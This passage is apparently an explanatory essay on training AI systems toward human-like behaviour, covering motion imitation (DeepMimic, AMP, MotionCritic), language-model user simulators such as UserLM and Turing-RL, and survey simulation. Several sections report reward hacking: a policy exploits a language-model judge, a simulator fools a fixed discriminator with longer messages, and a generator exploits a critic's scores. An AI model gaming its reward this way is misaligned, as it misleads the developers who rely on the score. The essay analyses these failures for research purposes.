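*Preference Transformer* (2023), a later method, taught Hopper a double backflip with 300 comparisons. The paper reports that a reward based only on the current moment failed at this task, because the reward has to reflect how many times the robot has already turned.

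### Tracking a recorded movement

Motion capture records an actor's pose many times per second. It does not record the forces in the actor's joints, so a policy cannot simply clone the actor's actions. DeepMimic instead rewards a simulated body for staying close to the recorded poses while it works out the forces by reinforcement learning:

reward = 0.7 × imitation + 0.3 × task

imitation = 0.65 × pose + 0.1 × joint speed + 0.15 × hands and feet + 0.1 × center of mass

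Each part of the imitation reward is 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the difference grows. The pose part is exp(−2 × the sum of squared angle differences). If ten joints are each off by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), it is 0.82, and if each is off by 0.3 radians, it is 0.17.

DeepMimic learned a backflip from a 1.75-second recording. Training took about 72 million steps, or roughly 28 days of simulated practice. When every attempt began at the start of the recording, the character never learned the flip and only made a small backward hop. Starting attempts at random moments of the recording, including in mid-air, solved this. DeepMimic also ended an attempt when the head or torso touched the ground, because otherwise a character could fall over and imitate the movement while lying down.

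The task reward can be a separate goal, such as hitting a target with a thrown ball. Peng and colleagues tested each reward alone and both together:

| Reward used in training | Spin kick hits the target | Thrown ball hits the target |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 19% | 5% |
| Task only | 55% | 93% |
| Both | 99% | 75% |

The policy trained only on the throwing task had the highest success rate, but it ran to the target with the ball instead of throwing it.

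People still had to write the formula for how closely the movements matched the recording, and the policy had to follow the recording's timing. The team describes the undisturbed movements as nearly indistinguishable from the recordings, but it did not have independent judges check this.

### How adversarial motion priors work

Tracking becomes awkward with many recordings, because something has to decide which clip the character should follow at each moment. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, replaced the distance formula with a discriminator. AMP stands for adversarial motion priors, where a motion prior is a learned measure of how closely a movement resembles the recorded style, whatever the task. The method adapts generative adversarial imitation learning to recordings that contain no actions:

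1. The developer collects motion clips in the desired style, without labeling them or putting them in order.
2. The character acts in the simulation and chooses target angles for its joints 30 times per second.
3. The discriminator receives pairs of consecutive moments, described by the speed of the pelvis, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet. It learns to output 1 for recorded pairs and −1 for the character's.
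4. Its output D becomes a style reward, max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²). This is 1 when D = 1, 0.75 when D = 0, and 0 when D = −1.
5. A separate, written reward measures the task, such as moving in a given direction at a given speed. The two rewards count equally.
6. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, the discriminator trains on the new movements, and the loop repeats.

The character learns how to move from the examples and what to achieve from the written reward. People also chose which features the discriminator receives, how to weight its reward against the written one and, for most tasks, the rule that ends an attempt after a fall.

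| System | What to achieve | How to move |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper's backflip | Comparisons | The same comparisons |
| DeepMimic | The recording, plus a written reward for any extra task | Written distance from the recording |
| AMP | Written task reward | Discriminator trained on recordings |

In theory, the changing style reward keeps the character's movements varied. For each movement, the best possible discriminator outputs (human − policy)/(human + policy), where the two terms are how often the movement occurs in the recordings and in the character's behavior. When these frequencies match, every movement gets a style reward of 0.75. Suppose people walk 70% of the time and jog 30%, and the task reward is 0.1 higher for jogging. If the style reward were fixed and equal for both gaits, the best policy would always jog. With the best discriminator, the style reward for walking rises as the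 character walks less, and the policy settles at about 61% walking.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that AMP is prone to mode collapse, in which a policy trained on many different clips imitates only a few of them.

The examples also limit what the character can achieve. The team trained policies to move at speeds between 1 and 5 meters per second, using three sets of clips. The policy trained on walking, jogging and running clips earned 90% of the maximum task reward, compared with 46% for walking clips alone and 63% for running clips alone. With the mixed set, the character switched from walking to jogging to running as the target speed rose, without being programmed to. The character also combined separate clips of walking and punching to walk up to a target and hit it.

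When the goal was to copy a single clip, DeepMimic's tracking matched the recording more closely than AMP in 18 of 20 cases. For the backflip, joint positions were off by an average of 7.6 centimeters with tracking and 15 centimeters with AMP. On the front flip, characters trained with AMP often shuffled forward instead of flipping.

### Simulated characters in 2025 and 2026

Separate rewards for task and style are still common. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds an AMP reward to a task reward for humanoid robots. It uses five-step sequences and separate discriminators for walking and recovery. *ADP* (2026) trains its discriminator on the body's dynamics over short windows instead of on poses. *MimicKit* (Peng, 2025) provides open-source code for the common motion-imitation methods.

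AMP trains a new discriminator for every policy, while some newer methods train a prior once, freeze it and reuse it. *PFM-HR* (2026) describes one such method, SMP, which turns a diffusion model trained on motion recordings into a reward. But a frozen prior gives a fixed score, which cannot keep a policy's mixture of movements in the same proportions as the recordings without another training term.

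Another approach uses the recordings to limit the possible movements and the task reward to choose among them. *NaP-Control* (2026) uses task rewards to train a policy that chooses the random noise a diffusion model turns into movement. This resembles the simulated hand that picked from a codebook of human movements.

Recordings are also becoming easier to obtain. *Learning to Control Physically-simulated 3D Characters via Generating and Mimicking 2D Motions* (2025) needs only 2D motion data instead of high-quality 3D motion capture.

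*FreeMusco* (2025) trains characters with simulated muscles and skeletons to move about without any motion data, and reports plausible movement that suits each body. This suggests that recordings are not always necessary, because the model of the body supplies some of the knowledge about natural movement. However, plausible walking is a weaker result than walking that matches how people walk, and it covers much less than the dances, kicks and stylized gaits that other systems learn from clips.

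### What people notice in generated movement

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) makes the best case for comparisons in animation. It covers generators that produce a moving figure directly, without simulating physics, and whose figures can jitter, float, slide their feet or push a hand through a leg.

To build the MotionPercept dataset, ten judges answered 18,260 questions about generated clips. Each question showed four 2.5-second clips generated from the same prompt, but not the prompt itself. Judges picked the most natural clip if the generator was MDM and the worst if it was FLAME. They could also answer that all four were good or all were bad, which they did for about 2% of groups. The dataset contains 52,563 pairs of a better and a worse clip.

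The judges agreed unusually often. When all ten answered the same 312 questions, they were unanimous on 82%, and any two agreed about 90% of the time. Their training partly explains this, since they had studied examples of faults to reject and passed a pilot test. The team also had batches redone when too many answers differed from an expert's.

MotionCritic is a reward model trained on these choices with the usual comparison formula. The table shows how often it and other measures chose the same clip in a pair as the judges, where guessing would give 50%:

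| Measure | MDM clips | FLAME clips |
|---|---|---|
| Simple distance from a recording of the same action | 57–63% | 45–60% |
| More advanced distance measures | 52–64% | 52–63% |
| Sudden changes in movement (acceleration, jerk) | 64–65% | 66–67% |
| Rules about contact with the ground | 54–72% | 56–70% |
| MoBERT, a model trained on about 1,400 human ratings | 49% | 52% |
| MotionCritic | 85% | 81% |

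A motion's distance from a recording agrees poorly with the judges' choices because a recording shows only one acceptable way to perform an action. MotionCritic's accuracy on MDM clips fell to 80% on judges whose choices it had not learned from.

Adding four of the rule-based measures to MotionCritic hardly improved its accuracy, and those four alone reached only 67%. In this case, the judges supplied information that the tested rules did not include.

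A comparison with a discriminator is missing. A discriminator like AMP's, which scores pairs of consecutive moments, also learns from recordings without measuring the distance to a particular clip. Its scores might have matched the judges' opinions more often than the distance measures did.

### What fine-tuning improved and harmed

The team then used MotionCritic to improve MDM, which had already trained for 350,000 steps on recordings. They continued the original training on recordings, added a reward for higher critic scores, and used a KL penalty to limit the change from one step to the next.

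| Fine-tuning steps | Critic score | Distance from recorded data (FID) | Matches the requested action | Variety overall | Variety within an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.13 | 98% | 6.66 | 2.15 |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.11 | 98% | 6.61 | 2.63 |
| 600 | 2.78 | 0.18 | 98% | 6.68 | 2.42 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 92% | 6.53 | 2.43 |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 88% | 6.57 | 3.04 |

FID measures how much the overall statistics of generated movements differ from those of recorded ones, so lower is better. Five new judges compared clips from different stages of training and found that quality kept improving. Jitter, twisted limbs and floating became much less common. This is stronger evidence than the rise in the critic score, since training aimed to raise that score directly.

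Up to 600 steps, the improvement had only small drawbacks. Variety barely changed overall and rose slightly within each action, though a measure of foot contact got somewhat worse. After 600 steps, the clips matched the requested action less often, and the distance from the recordings roughly tripled. The judges could not see the requested action in either the original dataset or the later test, so their choices did not reward the generator for performing it correctly. The rise in variety at 800 steps may therefore include movements that no longer fit the action.

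The movements probably stayed varied because the fine-tuning was short and still included the recordings. The team also stopped rewarding scores above 12, roughly the highest that recorded movements received. Without this limit, the model raised its average score by exploiting a few movements, and it performed worse overall.

These gains may be smaller for simulated bodies. A physics engine already prevents most floating and stops limbs from passing through the floor, so a character trained with AMP would have fewer faults for comparisons to remove.

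### Are people better judges of movement?

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* reports, citing psychological research, that the brain has specialized mechanisms for perceiving living movement and that people notice even slightly unnatural motion without special training. People have no obvious equivalent ability for judging traffic or chess. A short clip of one body also contains most of what a judge needs, whereas a traffic scene can involve dozens of road users. Tian and Goel's raters took far longer to compare crowded scenes than scenes with one road user. To say whether a chess move is typical of a 1500-rated player, a judge has to know how such players think.

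The argument is plausible, but these studies do not test it. None of them asked the same people to judge movement, driving and chess moves, and trained judges can agree closely and still be wrong about how people move.

In 120 pairs that compared MDM's clips with recordings of real people from its training data, the judges preferred the generated clip in 62.5% and the recording in 15.8%. They were probably right in many cases, because the recordings contain capture errors. When the team sorted 1,190 recorded movements into groups by critic score, the lowest group included such errors. The five new judges' ratings of the groups followed the critic's order, but FID did not. Comparisons can therefore help find faulty demonstrations.

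But the critic also gave low scores to some valid recordings from another collection, AMASS. Many of these showed people interacting with objects that were missing from the data, so the movements seemed to defy gravity. Including the objects would have explained the movements, just as more context might have explained the driver who braked for something outside the sensors' view.

The judges also rated each clip on its own merits and did not have to estimate how often people make that movement. Their instructions were to reject bodies that tilt until they lose balance and movements that stutter severely. Real people sometimes stumble, but a generator trained for long enough on these choices would probably stop generating stumbles.

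## Language models that imitate users

People often explain what they need from a chatbot over several messages, so developers want to test it in long conversations. Recruiting people to play the user in thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, and many developers use a second language model instead. They give this simulated user a goal, such as changing a flight, and it writes the user's messages, responding to the chatbot's replies.

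Simulated users also let developers train an assistant before real people use it. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), small assistants practiced with simulated users that also rated each reply. These assistants did better on a benchmark than assistants trained on a separate judge's ratings.

Chat logs supply plenty of demonstrations of how real users write.

### Why chat assistants make poor users

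The easiest way to simulate a user is to instruct an ordinary chat assistant to act as one. However, developers have trained assistants to give complete, tidy and agreeable replies, while real users leave things out, phrase requests confusingly and stop without saying goodbye. Part of this training relied on people comparing replies and choosing the one they would rather receive, which doesn't show what a user would write.

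In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested how easily an assistant model playing a user drops that role. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot replied that it was unsure and asked for help. GPT-4o, playing the user, then suggested an answer to its own question in about 61% of cases.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. Across 165 tasks, 451 people and 31 language models played customers with the same goals. The models tended to give all their details at once and rarely seemed unsure. When the agent made a mistake, the models quietly changed their approach, while people were more likely to push back. The agent succeeded more often with simulated customers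 than with people, so a developer who tested it only in simulation would overestimate how well it works with people. The models also rated the service too generously, and GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale.

The problem also occurs outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some common human behaviors and showed some behaviors that people did not.

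### UserLM

Naous and colleagues built a simulator called UserLM by behavior cloning. They used WildChat, a collection of logged conversations between people and ChatGPT, but trained the model to predict the user's messages instead of the assistant's:

1. They removed near-duplicates, which left 384,336 conversations, and assigned 90% of the users in each country to the training set.
2. GPT-4o summarized each conversation as a short goal without details. A simulator without a goal cannot be directed to a task, and one that receives every detail tends to repeat them.
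3. The model learned to predict each user message from the goal and the conversation so far. After the chatbot's last reply, it learned to output a marker that ends the conversation.

Training started from a base model, which had learned only to predict text. Starting from the assistant version of the same model gave worse predictions of what users write, and the larger assistant was a worse starting point than the smaller one.

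On PRISM, a separate collection of conversations, the larger UserLM, with 8 billion parameters, had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 20.8 for the best model from outside the UserLM family. The team also measured six kinds of behavior:

| Measure | GPT-4o as the user | UserLM | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| Words copied from the stated goal | 7.7% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
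| Ending the conversation where the real user did (100 is perfect) | 1 | 64 | |
| Probability of human authorship, according to an AI-text detector | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Staying in the user's role | 39% | 94% | |
| Keeping to the goal when the chatbot suggests another topic | 71% | 95% | |

Naous and colleagues then used the simulators to test GPT-4o as an assistant on 65 math and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. They conclude that the lower figure is a more realistic estimate.

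That may be true, but the team did not have real people attempt the same tasks, so the drop does not show which estimate is closer to the truth. Some of the drop may come from UserLM's faults. UserLM conveyed about 76% of the information needed for the task, compared with roughly 85% for the GPT simulators. It also added demands the task did not include, such as a particular function name, far more often. An assistant can fail a test because it followed such a demand or never received a requirement.

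Zhou and colleagues combined four kinds of behavior, the agent's success rate and the ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. UserLM scored 62.0, lower than 11 of the 12 prompted assistants in the main table. It reacted to errors much as people did, but it spread information over the conversation differently.

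The two results can both be right, because the studies compared simulators with different groups of people. WildChat users came to ChatGPT with their own goals, while the τ-bench participants were paid to act out detailed instructions. The index also compares simulators and people on one number per measure, so a simulator that always behaves like the average person can score well.

### Training assistants against different simulators

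If realistic simulated users are useful, an assistant that practices with them should work better with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. Another was the same model after behavior cloning on WildChat users' messages. In both cases, two other language models scored the conversations, and the assistant was trained on their scores with reinforcement learning.

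Afterward, 283 people each worked on a writing task with two assistants side by side. At every turn, for at least five turns, they picked the reply they preferred. The team also used WildBench, in which language models check replies in 1,024 real user conversations against a list of requirements.

| Comparison | Chosen by people | Wins on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the cloned user, against the starting assistant | 58.1% | 68.4% |
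| Trained with the cloned user, against trained with the role-player | 57.3% | 63.9% |
| Trained with the role-player, against the starting assistant | 50.6% | 55.4% |

Practice with the role-playing model brought no measurable benefit with real people. The assistant had learned to do well with that particular partner. When the role-player acted as the user, this assistant scored 88.5 out of 100, almost the same as the 88.7 of the assistant trained with the cloned user. When the cloned user took that role, it scored 72.9 and the other assistant scored 82.5. The self-play drivers similarly did well only among copies of themselves.

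Giving the role-player a personality, such as impatience, and a real opening message made it a better training partner, but not as good as the cloned user. Using a larger role-playing model brought no significant improvement, but using a larger cloned model did. When the cloned model's size increased from 7 billion to 32 billion parameters, the trained assistant's win rate against the starting assistant on WildBench rose from 67.9% to 75.0%.

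The results probably do not apply equally to all tasks. On WildBench, the cloned user's advantage was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, and not significant in math or coding. The team chose writing tasks for the human study partly to avoid collecting private information, but this meant the study also tested the kind of task where the simulator mattered most. WildBench also comes from the same source as the cloned user's training data, though from different conversations.

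Suh and colleagues did not include a simulator trained on judgments of human-likeness, so their study shows the value of demonstrations but not what comparisons could add.

### How Turing-RL rewards human-like replies

In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced Turing-RL, which uses such judgments to train a model to predict what a particular person will write next. The model's input is the current conversation, some of the person's earlier conversations, and a short description of their habits that another model wrote from those earlier conversations. The team tested the method on chats from PRISM and discussions from Reddit.

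Training began with behavior cloning on real replies. Each reply came with a short explanation, written by a language model, of what might have led the person to write it. Reinforcement learning followed, on the messages of different people:

1. The policy, a model with 8 billion parameters, writes four possible replies for each situation.
2. A much larger language model acts as the judge. It sees the person's history, the current conversation, one of the four replies and the reply the person really wrote, in random order.
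3. The judge gives a score from 1 to 7 for which of the two the person wrote.
4. The score, capped at 5, becomes the reward, which is (score − 1)/6.

| Score | Meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The real reply is definitely the person's | 0 |
| 2 | The real reply is very likely the person's | 0.17 |
| 3 | The real reply is more likely the person's | 0.33 |
| 4 | The judge cannot tell | 0.50 |
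| 5 | The model's reply is more likely the person's | 0.67 |
| 6 or 7 | The model's reply is very likely or definitely the person's | 0.67 |

In early experiments, the policy learned to write replies that the judge rated substantially more human than the real ones. Wang and colleagues treat this as a sign that the policy is exploiting the judge, so they added the cap, which means the policy gains nothing from raising a score above 5. They also penalize replies that are much shorter or longer than the real one. A chat reply gets no penalty if it is between 0.6 and 1.4 times the real length.

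The cap reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a 5 still earns more than a 4. Suppose that in some situation a person asks a follow-up question 70% of the time and changes the subject 30% of the time. The judge finds follow-up questions slightly more typical. It gives a model's follow-up a 5 against a real change of subject and a 4 against a real follow-up. It gives a model's change of subject a 3 against a real follow-up and a 4 against a real change of subject. The average rewards are

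follow-up: 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.55

change of subject: 0.7 × 0.33 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.38

The policy gets the highest average reward by always asking a follow-up question. A cap at 4 would not change this, because the follow-up would still average 0.50 and the change of subject 0.38. The judge compares each reply with a real one, but averaging the scores over the person's possible replies gives each kind of reply a fixed value, like the two roads in the fork example. Turing-RL does penalize KL divergence from the cloned model, but with a weight of only 0.001.

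Wang and colleagues justify their reward by arguing that behavior cloning trains a model to match one specific reply, although the same person could have written many others. That is a good objection to rewarding similarity to the recorded reply, but a weaker one to behavior cloning, which can learn a mixture of replies even if each situation appears only once in the recordings.

### What the human test measured

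The team recruited 360 people for a Turing-style test. Each participant read the history of ten real users and, for each, chose which of two replies the user had written. One was real and the other came from a model. The test covered 100 users from each source and three models, with 600 judgments for each combination. Besides Turing-RL and the cloned model it started from, it included a model trained with a reward for covering the same content as the real reply. The table gives the share of judgments in which people picked the model's reply, with 95% confidence intervals:

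| Model | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned only | 0.49 ± 0.06 | 0.41 ± 0.05 |
| Cloned, then similarity reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.52 ± 0.05 |
| Cloned, then Turing-RL | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.05 |

In Suh and colleagues' study, a higher percentage was better because people were choosing the assistant they preferred to use. Here the ideal result is 0.50, the average for a model that writes each reply as often as the person does. The model's result was 0.57, meaning people picked its reply more often than the real one, as judges had done with some game characters. A judge who noticed this pattern and reversed every choice would identify the real reply 57% of the time, so the model's replies still differ from people's.

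The earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose judges pick the follow-up question whenever only one of the two replies is a follow-up question, and guess otherwise. A model that asks follow-ups 70% of the time, as the person does, wins 50% of its comparisons. One that asks them 84% of the time wins 57%, and one that always asks them wins 65%.

Some of the team's other results suggest that Turing-RL may have learned to stay on topic more than people do. In one published chat example, the real user changed the subject, while Turing-RL and the other models continued with the previous topic. A language-model judge also rated Turing-RL's chat replies as more specific to the conversation and the user than the real replies. But this is only one example and one average score, and the published tests did not measure how often the model changes the subject compared with people.

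A score of 0.50 does not prove a perfect match either. The cloned model scored 0.49 on chat, but it could have reached that score by losing when it wrote something clumsy and winning when it wrote something unusually typical. This may be why Wang and colleagues consider 0.57 an improvement. The Reddit result is easier to interpret. The cloned model scored 0.41, meaning people could often recognize it, and Turing-RL raised the score to 0.50. But the similarity reward did about as well, and the difference was not significant.

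The evidence for a gain over the cloned model is also stronger on Reddit (p = 0.0095) than on chat (p = 0.044). The team ran four such tests, and only the Reddit gain would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

### How far to trust the judges

The human participants did not know the people they read about, and the histories averaged more than 1,000 words. Participants took an average of 73 seconds to judge a Reddit pair and 51 seconds to judge a chat pair. Wang and colleagues say the human study supports broad trends but is not conclusive, especially for Reddit.

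They also compared the participants' majority votes with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, on 50 users from each source. The model usually identified the real reply at least as often as people did, but recognizing a real reply is different from estimating how often people write each kind of reply.

A language-model judge also relies on assumptions about how AI text looks. Its instructions list many habits to penalize, such as the phrase "let's break this down", overused dashes and unneeded emojis. People wrote this list from habits they had noticed, as the developers of the game characters did with wall collisions. A policy can learn to avoid every listed habit and still have others that the judge does not detect. Training and testing used different judge models but much the same criteria, so both judges may miss the same habits. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy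 may exploit these gaps, which makes the human test important despite its limits.

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that a language-model judge did not reliably encourage realistic behavior in their own training. They think much of what makes user messages sound natural is too implicit to list as instructions. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, learns from a discriminator instead, as in adversarial imitation learning.

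When the team kept the discriminator fixed, the simulator learned to fool it within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and ending conversations after fewer turns. They therefore retrained it every 25 steps. The overall reward for a conversation is

quality × (coverage + naturalness + ending)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or switches to the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator conveys. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator rates the user's messages as more likely real than simulated. The ending term rewards the simulator for stopping once it has conveyed every requirement and penalizes it for stopping earlier. As in character animation, written rules define most of the task, and recordings determine the style.

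Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid if it met the quality and ending criteria, covered at least 80% of the requirements and passed as human. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. Passing as human was a fairly lenient standard because it required fooling only one of three detectors, but the best prompted assistant, GPT-5.6-Sol, met it in only 10.2% of conversations.

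### Where the information about people came from

Comparisons helped in Turing-RL, most clearly on Reddit, where people could no longer tell the trained model's replies from real ones. But no person judged replies during training, and every comparison included the real reply, which showed what that particular person had written. The judge added general knowledge about how people write and its developers' rules about AI text. The similarity reward also used the real reply, and it matched Turing-RL on Reddit. The published experiments do not test Turing-RL with a judge that isn't given the real reply, so they do not show how much the judge contributes on its own.

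*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) trained a small language model to imitate a stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, without any examples of the stronger model's answers. DeepSeek estimated the probability that it had written each of the small model's answers itself, and the logarithm of that probability was the reward. The small model's accuracy on new questions rose by 12.4 percentage points in commonsense reasoning, 13.0 in math, 5.4 in programming and 11.9 in database queries.

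The small model was trained to imitate a more capable model, not a person, and its gains depended on the stronger model identifying correct answers as its own more readily than wrong ones. These gains do not show that the small model came to give each answer in the same proportion as the stronger one. The stronger model needed no examples to act as judge because it was judging whether an answer was its own. For simulated users, the equivalent would be to ask each person whether they would have sent a given message. None of these teams tried that during training, and such an answer would be close to a demonstration.

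## Which objectives need examples

"Human-like" had different meanings in chess, traffic, games, animation and chat. People's own comparisons trained the system in only two of the seven cases.

| Case | Meaning of "human-like" | Source of the training signal | Human comparisons in training | What comparisons changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Making each move as often as people of a given rating do | Game records | None | |
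| Cloned traffic | Doing each thing as often as recorded road users do | Driving logs | None | |
| Traffic with added rewards | The same | Driving logs, scores computed from them, written penalties | One study, TrafficRLHF | Fewer crashes and road departures; more realistic motion under three of five kinds of guidance |
| Self-play drivers and game partners | Fitting in with people | Written rewards, usually with some recorded behavior | None | |
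| Game characters | Passing as a person | Written rewards, recorded movements or play | None, though one team used a program's comparisons | The program's comparisons selected one of three human routes |
| Animated bodies | Moving naturally | Motion capture, written task rewards | One study, MotionCritic | Less jitter and floating; drift from the recordings after long training |
| Simulated chatbot users | Passing as a particular person | Chat logs | None, though a language model compared replies | People could no longer pick out the model's Reddit replies, but chose its chat replies over real ones |

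Both studies that trained on people's choices also kept training on recordings. The clearest gains were fewer crashes and fewer impossible movements, both faults that anyone can spot.

### Four kinds of objective

Four kinds of objective seem to need examples: matching how often each behavior occurs, following arbitrary conventions, reproducing details that judges do not notice, and imitating one person's manner. For each kind, one case supports this claim and another casts doubt on it.

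A judge who watches one clip cannot see how often something happens, so a developer needs examples to match how often people do things. CRAFT supports this. It steered a cloned traffic model with a fixed score for each movement, which made collisions rarer but probably also made the simulated futures more alike. GIGAFLOW partly counts against this, because its policy had no recordings and still scored higher on Waymo's realism test than several imitation models. Road layouts and the wish to arrive safely determine much of what drivers do, so a developer needs examples only for the remaining behavior, such as how many drivers wave someone else through.

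Examples matter most for conventions that nobody has written down. The best evidence on conventions comes from Diplomacy, where an agent that learned without human data played a strategy that did not fit with the one played by agents trained on human games. NOMAD, however, learned to drive on the correct side in a new city without cloning drivers there, probably because the map supplied that convention.

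People took the chat replies of Turing-RL's simulated users for the real ones more often than not, which shows that judges can miss a difference. Animation is a harder case, because judges agreed closely about faults that barely changed the measured distance from a recording, and some of the recordings contained capture errors. Whether an unnoticed detail matters depends on the purpose. If simulated drivers brake 0.2 seconds sooner than people do, a viewer will probably not notice, but at 30 meters per second the car travels 6 meters in that time, which can decide whether a test ends in a crash.

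The strongest evidence that copying one person's manner needs examples comes from chess, where 20 games were enough for Maia4All to predict a player's moves better. The game character that learned to use one particular jump pad is a harder case for this claim. Its designers wanted a manner that belonged to no particular player, and they could use comparisons to select it from what the cloned character already did. Designers can decide how an invented character behaves, whereas a real person's manner has to be observed.

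These kinds overlap. A convention is a behavior that nearly everyone shows but that could as easily have been rare, and a person's manner is how often that one person does various things. For each kind, the right answer depends on what certain people happen to do.

### Goals that need no examples

Winning at chess and avoiding collisions do not depend on people's habits. One test is whether the objective would change if people behaved differently. If every driver in a country switched to the other side of the road, a human-like simulated driver would have to switch too, but two overlapping cars would still count as a collision.

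A program can directly check some goals that don't involve matching human behavior, and a judge can often check the rest, as with Hopper's backflip. Unlike a target made of human behavior, these goals also let a system do better than people.

A small change in wording can determine whether a goal needs examples. A driving agent needs none to learn the goal "never collide", but it does need them to learn to "collide as often as people do", which is the goal for a simulator that has to expose a self-driving car's faults.

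### Matching the spread of opinions

Survey simulation is another test of the account above. Suppose a researcher wants a language model to answer a poll as a country would, with 60% of its simulated respondents choosing one answer and 40% the other. If the account is right, the model needs examples from that population to match those frequencies, and training it toward preferred answers should narrow the range of answers it gives.

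*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and Ladhak, 2023) compared models' answers with those of 60 US demographic groups. The mismatch was about as large as the divide between Democrats and Republicans on climate change, and steering the models toward a particular group did not eliminate it. Some models trained on human feedback leaned left, and the models reflected the views of widowed people and those aged 65 or over especially poorly. Kirk and colleagues studied how training on human feedback affects the diversity of outputs in a 2024 conference paper. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, described the output of models trained this way as low in entropy and skewed toward the more likely answers.

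A later paper, *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), locates the loss more precisely by testing one model at successive stages of training. Each prompt described a real World Values Survey respondent in about 60 words, including age, country, religion and values, and asked for that person's answer. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the simulated answers by that of the real ones. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as people's.

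| Stage of training | Spread compared with people | Answers matched exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, trained only to predict text | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After supervised tuning on example responses | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After preference tuning | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Half of the spread disappeared when the model trained on examples, before any preference training. Those examples showed how an assistant should respond, not how people in twelve countries answer surveys, so the model learned to imitate the wrong population. The loss therefore doesn't contradict the idea that examples preserve a mixture.

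The measurement is weak because the models always gave their most likely answer, so the spread reflects only differences between the described respondents. Random sampling made almost no difference in two models that Ziaei had tuned on the survey, but Ziaei did not test it on the four stages in the table.

Preference tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on the survey itself raised exact matches from 49.7% to 57.9% and lowered the spread further, from 0.64 to 0.50. The spread was 0.11 for Nigeria, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for Western, rich and industrialized countries. In a smaller model, cloning real answers lowered the spread from 0.73 to 0.68, and preference tuning lowered it to 0.62. This agrees with the account, although preference tuning also brought the smaller model's overall distribution of answers closer to the real one than cloning did.

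Exact matching rewards this narrowing, as it does in chess. Always giving the most common answer to each question would match 52.6% of respondents, and giving each country's most common answer would match 63.2%, with no variation within a country.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to simulate a population. In emulation, a model answers many times as an individual, and the answers form a distribution. In estimation, the model states the percentages directly. The team used 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey and measured the share of probability that would have to move to make the model's distribution match the survey's, so a lower share is better.

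| Model | Error when answering as individuals | Error when stating percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 32B, after post-training | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 0.142 |

On this measure, the base model's emulation was no better than giving every answer the same percentage, which has an error of 0.271. It did better on a second measure that gives credit for choosing a neighboring answer. Across the three pairs of models, base models shrank the differences between demographic groups to about 70% of their real size, and post-trained models roughly doubled them.

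The estimation results weaken the claim that frequencies need examples. A developer could ask a strong model for the percentages and then draw answers at random in those proportions, without collecting new survey responses. This approach requires a list of possible answers, which exists for a poll but not for a conversation. Drawing each answer separately would also lose the correlations between answers. If half the population supports both of two policies and the other half opposes both, independent draws would give half of the simulated people a combination that nobody holds. The approach also still depends on human data, because the model learned its percentages from human text.

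Post-training had mixed effects in other studies. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compared four stages of a 7-billion-parameter model on three surveys. Post-training moved its answers closer to people's on the World Values Survey and further away on the other two. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found in controlled experiments that post-training amplifies imbalances of opinion in the training text.

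*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports that training models on one side's survey answers made that side's view their default and made them harder to steer with prompts toward other perspectives. Further training on recognition questions alone made the models easier to steer than the base model, while the default stayed at about 90%. The network apparently still represented the other views, much as Maia-2 still represents good moves when it is set to play badly.

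Examples from the population being simulated help, and a developer may need fewer of them than a pollster would. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains a model on each group's answers and on the differences between groups. The model's estimates were closer to the true distribution than the training data was, and the method reduced the amount of real data needed by up to 69%.

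### Whom to copy, and which errors

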